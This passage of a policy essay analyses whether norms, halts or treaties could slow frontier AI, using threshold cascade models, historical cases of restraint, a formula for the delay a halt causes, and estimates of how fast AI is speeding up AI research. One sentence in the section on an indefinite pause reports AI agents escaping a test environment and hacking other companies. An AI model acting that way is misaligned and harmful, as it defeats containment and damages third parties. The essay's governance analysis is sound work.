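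Discovery must also come early enough to matter. Scientists punished He Jiankui only after the twins were born. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the same problem for AI as a game between two countries. Under the payoffs it assumes, both countries gain if both hold back, but a country that holds back alone is exposed to its rival. Their agreement lasts only while each has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. So q should be the chance that a defector is discovered before it gains an unbeatable lead.

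Governments could raise q. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a plan to move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track chip production so that only those centres receive new chips. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), this is feasible largely because advanced chip-making is complex and centralised. Inspectors would still have to work out what the chips were doing. AI Impacts notes that anyone can recognise a nuclear power station early in its construction, but a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine.

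The same proposed agreement would also try to raise S. According to the proposal, most researchers want to be "law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens", so pushing dangerous research outside accepted norms would probably have a large effect. This is plausible because a company can't build much if it can't recruit researchers. But working at a frontier laboratory currently brings researchers money and prestige.

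### How one departure can undo a norm

V, S and P also depend on what everyone else does. The first company to break a norm gets all the blame, but the tenth gets hardly any. A norm can therefore collapse even if most of its followers want it to continue.

In a hypothetical group of ten AI firms, numbered 0 to 9, firm k holds back only if at least k others do. Firm 0 always holds back, while firm 9 does so only if all the others do. If all ten are holding back, every firm's condition is met and the norm is stable.

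Suppose a new owner takes over firm 0 and abandons the norm. Nine firms remain, and each can see eight others holding back. That isn't enough for firm 9, so it leaves. Firm 8 now sees only seven others and leaves too, then firm 7, and so on until no firm follows the norm.

The damage depends on which firm leaves first. If firm 9 leaves, each remaining firm still sees eight others taking part, so no other firm leaves. If firm 5 leaves, firms 6 to 9 follow, but firms 0 to 4 stay. The norm can therefore survive losing its most reluctant supporter far more easily than losing its most committed one.

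If each firm instead stays as long as at least five others do, a single departure doesn't cause any more, because each of the nine remaining firms still sees eight others. The norm survives up to four departures. After a fifth, each remaining firm sees only four others, and they all leave at once. These firms require slightly more participation on average than those in the first group (five others rather than 4.5), yet their norm is much more robust.

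These examples adapt a model from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), in which each person in a crowd of 100 will riot once a certain number of others have. If those numbers run from 0 to 99, the first rioter sets off the second, and so on until everybody riots. But if the person who needed one other rioter now needs two, only the first person riots. Newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical. The outcome for the ten firms is just as sensitive to a small change in what one firm requires. If firm 9 needed only eight others instead of nine, firm 0's departure would have no further effect.

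Hanson expects a norm to survive a lone defector because the defector takes all the blame. This holds for the firms that would leave only after five others had, but not for the first group. Outsiders usually cannot tell which kind of group it is until someone leaves.

Judging by what the leading AI companies have said about their own thresholds, they resemble firm 9. One careless rival is enough to let OpenAI relax its safeguards, or to release Anthropic from its promise to match its competitors' safety. In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances, which is weaker than a commitment. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested no company could slow down alone without regulators getting involved.

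Thresholds also determine whether a norm can start. If none of the first ten firms is holding back at the outset, firm 0 starts by itself, firm 1 joins it, and eventually all ten hold back. But if each firm needs five others, nobody starts, although all ten would continue once they had begun. Six of them would have to start together, so that each could see five others holding back. The more robust norm is therefore much harder to establish, which is a good reason for companies or governments to announce restraint jointly.

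Accidents can sometimes start collective action that has stalled. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people in the model occasionally act before reaching their threshold, or fail to act after reaching it. A little of this randomness made the outcome depend less on the exact mix of thresholds, and could start a movement that nobody had been willing to lead. But these effects were much stronger in larger groups, and only a handful of companies build frontier AI. When an accident led OpenAI to pause training in the summer of 2026, no other leading company is known to have paused with it.

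The taboo on geoengineering research did collapse in something like a cascade. Scientists had largely avoided the subject for about three decades when one prominent researcher broke the taboo in 2006. The number of papers on geoengineering grew more than twentyfold within two years, according to AI Impacts. Evidently, many scientists had been willing to study it once someone respected went first. But opposition still blocks most outdoor experiments, so the collapse of one norm does not always end a stricter, related one.

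### What sustained the norms and what broke them

Low private gain did the most to sustain the norms. It is the only feature shared by cloning, heritable genome editing and mirror life, where nearly everybody has held back. The next most important factor was a small number of gatekeepers. In 1974 a few dozen biologists and a handful of funders could stop a whole line of research. But a small group helps only if all its members agree, and in 1939 a single French laboratory defeated Szilard's plan.

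Third, substitutes reduce the private gain from breaking a norm without anyone having to punish violators. Stem cells made from skin removed the main respectable reason to clone embryos, embryo testing replaces editing for most couples, and Germany had coal as an alternative to nuclear power. Fourth, the act is visible, since a baby or a reactor is hard to hide for long. However, several American scientists knew about He Jiankui's plan and did not raise the alarm in public.

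National law ranks fifth on the record so far. Many countries have had no law against cloning a baby, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned one there. Law matters more when defectors don't care what scientists think of them, so it would rank higher for the embryo-editing startups and for AI companies. Disgust ranks last, mainly because it is hard to separate from low demand. The first two places are fairly secure, but the order of the other four is a matter of judgement.

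Frontier AI has few gatekeepers but not much else on this list. A company that stops building stronger models gives up a great deal of money and has no good substitute to sell. A training run is also easier to hide than a reactor. *Paths Untaken*, a 2022 Verfassungsblog essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, names other features that helped past restraint and are weaker in AI. Some abandoned technologies needed a long programme of work before there was anything to sell, whereas AI companies sell a new product every few months. Some belonged to a single institution that could cancel them. Maas also included public aversion, which in AI's case has become considerably stronger since 2022, at least in the United States.

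Restraint can reinforce itself, too. Normally the cost of a technology falls as companies build more of it. By limiting the number of reactors, opponents of nuclear power also limited what engineers learned about building them cheaply and safely. AI Impacts thinks this helped keep reactors uncompetitive, but is unsure whether the same would happen with AI. Developers can probably learn a lot from models they test privately and never release.

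Military rivalry did the most damage to norms. A government that fears losing a war will accept almost any loss of standing, and in the 1940s that fear ended any chance of a shared decision not to build the bomb. Rewards for the first defector did the second most damage. They ended Google's caution about chatbots in less than ten weeks, the fastest collapse of any norm that was costing its followers money.

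Commercial promise comes third. It helped loosen the rules on recombinant DNA and is now the main threat to the norm on embryo editing. The rising cost of restraint comes fourth. Higher gas prices turned several European governments back towards nuclear power, although reactors had not become any safer. Evidence of safety is fifth, and it is the best reason for a norm to end. Cheaper tools come last only because they have not yet caused a norm to collapse, but they could eventually do so by increasing the number of gatekeepers from a few to thousands.

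AI already faces the first three of these pressures, and the fourth grows whenever a rival gets ahead. A serious accident might counter them by showing that the technology is dangerous, but a norm that depended on such accidents would form only after the first one.

### Which cases people remember

Any list of restrained technologies depends on what historians happened to notice. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, restrained or abandoned. In online comments, Maas described the project as ongoing and said many of the cases needed much more analysis.

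The cases vary widely. Maas writes in Verfassungsblog that weavers could have used the flying shuttle thousands of years before its introduction in 1733, but apparently never thought of it. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. In the 1960s the United States put vast numbers of copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, but later abandoned the idea. Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

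Few of these cases would pass AI Impacts' test. Nobody resisted the temptation to use the flying shuttle, and Teller's bomb had no obvious military use. Maas also suggests that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century partly because buyers thought petrol cars were more masculine, but poor batteries are a simpler explanation. A technology that disappeared because hardly anybody wanted it can easily be mistaken for an example of restraint.

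The most relevant cases in the collection are military. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also gave up on radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. These cases show that governments sometimes refuse weapons they might have wanted. But a treaty and American pressure helped end several of the nuclear programmes, so the nuclear cases are weaker evidence for informal norms.

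Maas thinks people generally underestimate how common restraint is, because weapons that armies cancelled are remembered less than those they built. Historians may also assume that a cancelled technology could never have worked. *The Road Not Taken*, a paper on how people evaluate inventions, makes the related argument that once one approach has succeeded, people struggle to see why anyone found the alternatives plausible. If that is right, some abandoned technologies looked much more promising at the time than they do now.

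However, people also forget failed norms. In 1139 a church council condemned the use of crossbows against Christians, and armies went on using them. Lists of restrained technologies rarely include such failures, because the technology exists and looks as though nobody ever tried to stop it. Retellings also make the successes look neater than they were. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) relays the claim that scientists everywhere observed the moratorium on recombinant DNA. That seems true of the pause itself, but a team in San Francisco broke the replacement rules within a year of their publication.

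No one can calculate how often norms work, because nobody has compiled a list of the failures. If 40 of the 160 candidates were cases of real restraint and 40 similar attempts had failed, norms would have succeeded half the time. With 400 failures, they would have succeeded only once in eleven attempts. Maas's collection is good evidence that people can refuse a promising technology, but it barely helps to estimate how likely they are to refuse the next one.

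### Whether competition wins in the end

Even the successes might belong to an unusual period of history. Guive Assadi worries about what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but an area of farmland could feed more people, so farming societies tended to win when the two fought over land. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although no one had decided that they should.

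Assadi accepts that modern countries often do things that seem to put them at a disadvantage, but gives two reasons why this freedom may not last. First, people today are far richer than they need to be to survive, so they can make inefficient choices and still survive. If growth eventually reaches a limit while populations keep rising, they may no longer be able to. Second, technology now changes too quickly for competition to eliminate the practices that work badly with any particular set of tools. If technological change slowed down, competition would eliminate them.

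Assadi thinks three things could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between many actors, or a technology that makes defence so much easier than attack that people can safely ignore their rivals. If such a future is inevitable when all three are absent, its probability is at least the chance of no world government, times the chance of no strong coordination given that, times the chance of no defensive advantage given both. Assadi offers no estimates, but with illustrative values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, this minimum is about one in three. So to dismiss the danger, someone has to be very confident that at least one of the three will arrive.

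Neither of Assadi's reasons implies that a norm on AI would fail soon. Limits to growth are probably a long way off, and technological change is getting faster. But competition affects companies much faster than countries. Germany can survive decades of expensive energy policy, while Google began losing researchers within a few years because of its caution. An AI company that holds back alone may not stay at the frontier long enough for its example to matter. Assadi's argument is therefore a better reason to doubt restraint by individual companies than restraint by governments.

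The main reply, which Assadi himself sets out, is that technology may also make coordination easier. Rivals often fail to reach a deal because neither knows how strong or determined the other is. Reliable lie detectors would help, and so might cryptographic methods that let a country prove one fact about its weapons without revealing anything else. Rivals also fail because neither can trust the other to keep its word. Each could put a large sum in escrow and forfeit it if it cheats, as some researchers have proposed for environmental treaties. More speculatively, they could build "treaty bots", machines that enforce an agreement by themselves.

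In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, Turkey, shared their waters without an outside authority. They divided the waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them, and moved along by one spot each day. They could easily police the arrangement themselves because anyone could see a boat in the wrong place. AI companies have no comparable way to monitor one another yet, since none of them can see what the others are training.

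Better tools can also help cheats. In 2015 the Nuclear Threat Initiative helped to set a programming contest in which entrants wrote software for checking that a country was dismantling nuclear warheads, and tried to hide a flaw in it that expert readers would miss. The winning program would accept an object containing only a very small amount of fissile material as a real warhead, so a country using it could have kept weapons it claimed to have destroyed. Assadi doubts that advanced AI systems will coordinate almost perfectly by showing one another their code, as some writers expect. If those systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may be no easier for them to read than human brains are for us.

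## How much delay a norm could bring to AI

A norm could slow frontier AI for a while even if competition eventually erodes it. The length of the delay depends more on the best developer that doesn't follow the norm than on the companies that do follow it.

### A formula for the delay

Suppose the leading developers stop building stronger models for T months. The best developer that carries on has a lag of L months, and it advances at r times the leaders' former speed, where r is at most 1. At the end of the halt, the delay to the frontier is the smaller of

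T and L + (1 − r)T

To derive this, we measure progress in months at the leaders' former speed. Without a halt, the frontier would have advanced by T. During the halt, the follower advances by rT, but the first L of that only brings it to where the leaders stopped, so it pushes the frontier forward by rT − L. The delay is therefore T − (rT − L), or L + (1 − r)T. If the follower doesn't catch up during the halt, the frontier doesn't move and the delay is T.

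Take a halt of 24 months and a follower 7 months behind. If r is 1, the follower draws level after 7 months and advances the frontier for the other 17, so the delay is 7 months. If r is 0.5, the follower needs 14 months to draw level and makes only 5 months' progress in the remaining 10, so the delay is 19 months. Other values give these delays:

| Follower | 12-month halt | 24-month halt | 60-month halt |
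|---|---|---|---|
| L = 3, r = 1 | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| L = 3, r = 0.5 | 9 months | 15 months | 33 months |
| L = 7, r = 1 | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| L = 7, r = 0.5 | 12 months | 19 months | 37 months |

If the follower keeps up the leaders' old speed, extending the halt beyond L adds no further delay. The length of a long halt's delay therefore depends much more on r than on L, though the follower has little effect on a short halt. With a lag of 4 months and an r of 0.7, the six-month pause requested in the 2023 open letter would cause a delay of 5.8 months. People who say that a brief pause is pointless because China would catch up are mistaken about the arithmetic, though they may be right that nobody will agree to one.

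The formula assumes that the leaders can build on the follower's work as soon as they resume. If they had to repeat it themselves, the delay would be longer.

### How far behind the followers are

If Anthropic stopped alone, OpenAI or Google would catch up. They are probably only weeks behind, so even a long halt would delay the frontier by weeks. If all the leading American companies stopped, the company catching up would probably be Chinese.

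The best Chinese models with public weights are about three months behind the best proprietary ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures each open model's lag from the date when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, up from 64 when Moonshot published its weights a month earlier. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so figures taken at release make followers look closer than they usually are.

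Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average lag for open-weight models since January 2026 at four months; its earlier estimate was three. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the United States is about seven months ahead of China.

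The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones, across 17 benchmarks in total. Developers can tune a model to public questions, even by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide to real ability. All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. A lag of about five months seems a reasonable central guess.

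The United States, like China, has followers. Raschka found that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Amazon can buy any chip it wants, so a norm that covered only the three or four leading laboratories would not bind a well-equipped follower in their own country.

### How fast a follower could go alone

Developers behind the frontier depend on the leaders in several ways, and a halt would affect each one differently. Chinese developers, for example, have trouble getting the best AI chips because of American export controls. A halt would not lift those controls, but it would leave chip makers with stock that the leaders no longer needed for training. Chip makers' support for a halt is doubtful. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already dissented from Amodei's call to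 slow down when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies backed it in September 2026. The American and Chinese governments did not take up the proposal either.

Followers also learn from leaders' papers and from their models' answers. Training a model on a stronger model's answers is called distillation, and OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of it in January 2025. A follower could keep doing this during a halt only until it caught up, because then there would be no stronger model to copy. If a follower seven months behind advanced at full speed until it caught up and at half speed afterwards, it would make 8.5 months' progress beyond the old frontier during a 24-month halt. The delay would be 15.5 months, instead of the 7 months if it had continued at full speed.

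Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest that followers can nearly match leading models with much less computing power. Moonshot trained its Kimi K2.5 model, released in January 2026, with about an eleventh of the computing power that OpenAI had used for GPT-5, released the previous August. The two score almost the same on Epoch's index. General improvements in training methods over those six months probably explain only a small part of the saving. The rest could come from copying, a more efficient design, or an error in the figure for GPT-5, which Epoch labels speculative. If the saving comes from copying, r would fall sharply once the leaders stopped, but if it comes from a more efficient design, r would stay high.

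Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, reports that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. Open models would move ahead in about eleven months if both rates held, but the open rate is a poor guide to how fast a developer would advance once in front, because one that is catching up can follow a route others have already found. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, and that only real revenue brings in more investment. During a halt, customers who wanted the strongest model would take their feedback and money to the follower.

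None of this determines r precisely. If r is 0.7 and the lag is five months, a two-year halt by all the leading American companies would delay the frontier by about a year. Less likely but still plausible values give delays of three months to almost two years.

### Faster progress raises the cost of waiting

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It based the estimate on eleven weeks at the company, where it interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI doing research work, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the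 findings.

The published evidence does not fully support METR's conclusion. Scores on an internal index have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but only 1.4 times as fast when METR includes models from all developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. But METR has inside knowledge and took no payment, so its judgement deserves weight even where nobody else can check it.

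Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling implies a much larger effect on the researchers' own work. Cotra works at METR but not on this assessment. Models improve through better methods and more computing power. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power is fixed, tripling the output takes nine times the labour. After allowing for uncertainty and for good ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates a labour speed-up of roughly ten times. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed balance between labour and computing power, but Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure of about twelve.

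Because the pace has doubled, a company that halts for six months now gives up as much progress as it would have in a full year at the old pace, and a rival that ignores the norm gains as much. The damage to a company's reputation from breaking the norm does not double. If the acceleration compounds, as Cotra thinks it could, the temptation to break the norm will keep growing.

The same acceleration could make a halt more effective. If the leaders are moving twice as fast because of their own unreleased models, a follower without such models might manage an r of only about 0.5. A two-year halt with a five-month lag would then cause a 17-month delay. But followers can also use AI in their research, including models that the leaders sell to the public.

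### Halting, slowing or forbidding one kind of work

Leaders could also slow down without stopping. If they continue at s times their former speed, the delay is the smaller of (1 − s)T and L + (1 − r)T. For example, slowing by a quarter for two years produces a delay of 6 months, even if a follower 7 months behind continues at full speed. A complete halt would add only one more month and would put the follower in front, so slowing is a much better choice when followers are fast. A halt achieves far more than slowing when followers are slow. If r is 0.5 for the same follower, a two-year halt produces a delay of 19 months, compared with 6 months from slowing.

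Longer testing and staged release would slow development very little because companies can keep training in the meantime, as they can during government reviews. Making a company wait before it uses a new model in its own research would cause more delay, provided the wait was much longer than Anthropic's 14 days. Lower investment would slow everyone who depends on new chips, probably including some followers.

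A norm against AI that improves itself would target the main cause of the recent acceleration. If Anthropic's speed has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, removing that part would cut the speed from 2 to 1.2 times its earlier level, or by 40%. Over a year, this would delay the company by almost five months. With METR's low and high figures of 1.3 and 3 instead of 2, the delay would be about two and six months, respectively.

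But Anthropic's models already write most of its code, so a norm this broad would forbid much of its engineers' daily work. A narrower norm could forbid AI from running important research without human direction. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described early signs of such contributions. Companies would give up little by agreeing to the narrower norm now, because it would not slow them until AI could do the forbidden work.

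Breaches of these norms would differ greatly in how easily outsiders could see them:

| Norm | What outsiders could see | When they would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| No training of stronger models | A busy data centre, which might be doing other work | When the company releases the model |
| Slower training | Almost nothing | Perhaps never |
| Longer testing or staged release | An early release | The same day |
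| Less investment | Chip orders, building work, company accounts | Within months |
| No AI-run AI research | Almost nothing | Perhaps never without inside access |

The speed of AI progress is especially hard to judge from outside the labs. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could be read as showing one jump followed by ordinary progress, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

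Companies' own reports are not a reliable substitute. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its progress significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that the private version called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but says they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a careful company with an outside reviewer can leave this much doubt, a less careful one would have plenty of room to cheat on a norm about speed.

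Release norms are the easiest to police but do little to slow development. Limits on investment would be visible and effective, but they would require investors to give up the returns they hope for.

### Could a pause last for decades?

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Barnett estimated a 10 to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Governments could ban it outright, keep extending a temporary halt, or regulate it so strictly that nobody could build it. He thought repeated extensions were the natural outcome because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe, especially one that might hide its intentions.

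Yet Barnett also argued that a pause of more than a few decades would probably need something like a world government. He first pointed to tax havens, which persist because any country that undercuts the others' taxes on capital attracts their money, even though most governments would like a high minimum tax. A country that developed advanced AI while others held back might gain far more. He also pointed to the price of computation, which has halved every two to three years since 1945. Even if a ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, progress could undo the increase within about a decade. Better methods make AI cheaper still, and stopping people from finding them could require policing research and speech worldwide.

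His two positions are compatible, because a ban could last fifteen years and still fail before fifty. But he thought a long ban would probably be harmful, since the surveillance needed to maintain it could permanently damage free societies.

AI Impacts replied that people would have made the same mistake about nuclear power. Someone told in 1978 that America would not complete any reactor started from then on until 2023 might have expected a war, an economic collapse or a police state. Instead, regulators made reactors uneconomical, and society otherwise carried on as normal. AI Impacts also argues that better methods would arrive much more slowly during a pause, because money and talented people would leave the field, and that American law can apply to people who move abroad. It adds that a police state would be no easier to sustain than ordinary rules, since each generation has to persuade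 the next to keep its institutions.

Events since 2023 have weakened parts of both arguments. None of Barnett's three routes has yet led to a lasting restriction on development. He also called the case for an AI catastrophe abstract, which is harder to maintain now that AI agents have escaped from a test environment and hacked other companies. The incident should make restrictions more likely than they looked in 2023. His point about cost has held up. Kimi K2.5 is far more capable than the original GPT-4 but used only about a quarter of the computing power that Epoch estimates for GPT-4.

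AI Impacts' reply relied on innovation staying in a few places and not moving when regulators suppress it. China already has a second group of strong developers, so innovation would not have to move. The reply also relied on politicians treating promises about AI like any other hype, but American, Chinese and European leaders now plan their economies around AI. The reply's strongest remaining point is that only a few companies can make advanced chips. Governments could therefore restrict training for some years without watching every citizen, though restrictions would become less effective as training gets cheaper.

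For an informal norm, the formula supports Barnett's view. If the leading American companies held back for ten years, and followers started five months behind and advanced at 0.7 times the leaders' old speed (r = 0.7), the delay would be 41 months. A full ten-year delay would require every follower to advance at less than a twenty-fourth of that old speed. Disapproval alone is very unlikely to achieve that, but it might well support a pause of a few months, which would not require a world government.

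### What a verified agreement would add

An agreement that included China would remove the closest foreign follower from the calculation. L would then be the lag of a country much further behind, and r would probably be lower because that country would have fewer chips. Inspections would also raise the chance of detecting cheating early, and a joint start would help companies that would hold back only if their rivals did.

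Finke considers a treaty between NATO members and China that caps the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Even this cap would not stop progress, since methods and data would keep improving. In the scenario he examines, members cannot shut down one another's data centres, so they stay in the treaty mainly because breaking it would damage their reputations. Such a treaty would still depend on a norm, although it would define a breach far more clearly than an informal norm would. Other proposals go further and give each side a key to the other's AI infrastructure, so that either side could stop both sides' systems.

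A treaty can also control how restraint ends. Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for raising the cap, and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months because that is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members could respond before an outsider caught up. Companies following an informal norm don't have to give notice, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause by publishing a new policy.

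### Objections to delay

Delay has drawbacks even if everybody cooperates. Barnett expects advanced AI to make people enormously richer and to speed up cures for disease and ageing, so waiting would harm many people alive today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that even a delay of over ten million years could be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Barnett replies that this argument gives too little weight to people who already exist and assumes that our descendants will still share our values after the wait.

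The case for a short delay doesn't depend on Bostrom's assumptions. Suppose, for illustration, that postponing AI by a year would lead to 10 million deaths that AI could have prevented. Among the roughly 8.2 billion people alive today, the delay would still prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than 0.12 percentage points. It is harder to tell whether the extra year would lower the risk at all, which depends on whether people use it for safety research and better institutions.

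A halt could also put a less cautious developer in the lead. In the example with a lag of 7 months and an r of 1, the developer that rejected the norm would be ahead for the last 17 months of the halt. The formula counts this as a gain of 7 months, but that delay could be worth less than keeping the more cautious developers in the lead.

Finally, progress may jump when a pause ends. If companies keep buying chips and thinking up new methods during the pause, they can use them all as soon as they resume. After a 12-month delay, leading companies that advanced at twice their former speed would be back on their old course within a year, with less time to test each model along the way. Barnett thinks fear of such a jump could make governments reluctant to end a pause.

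The jump would be smaller if companies also stopped expanding their data centres, but they would still want chips to run their existing models for customers. Under Finke's treaty, members would raise the cap in small steps, whereas with an informal norm the first company to resume would set the pace for the others.
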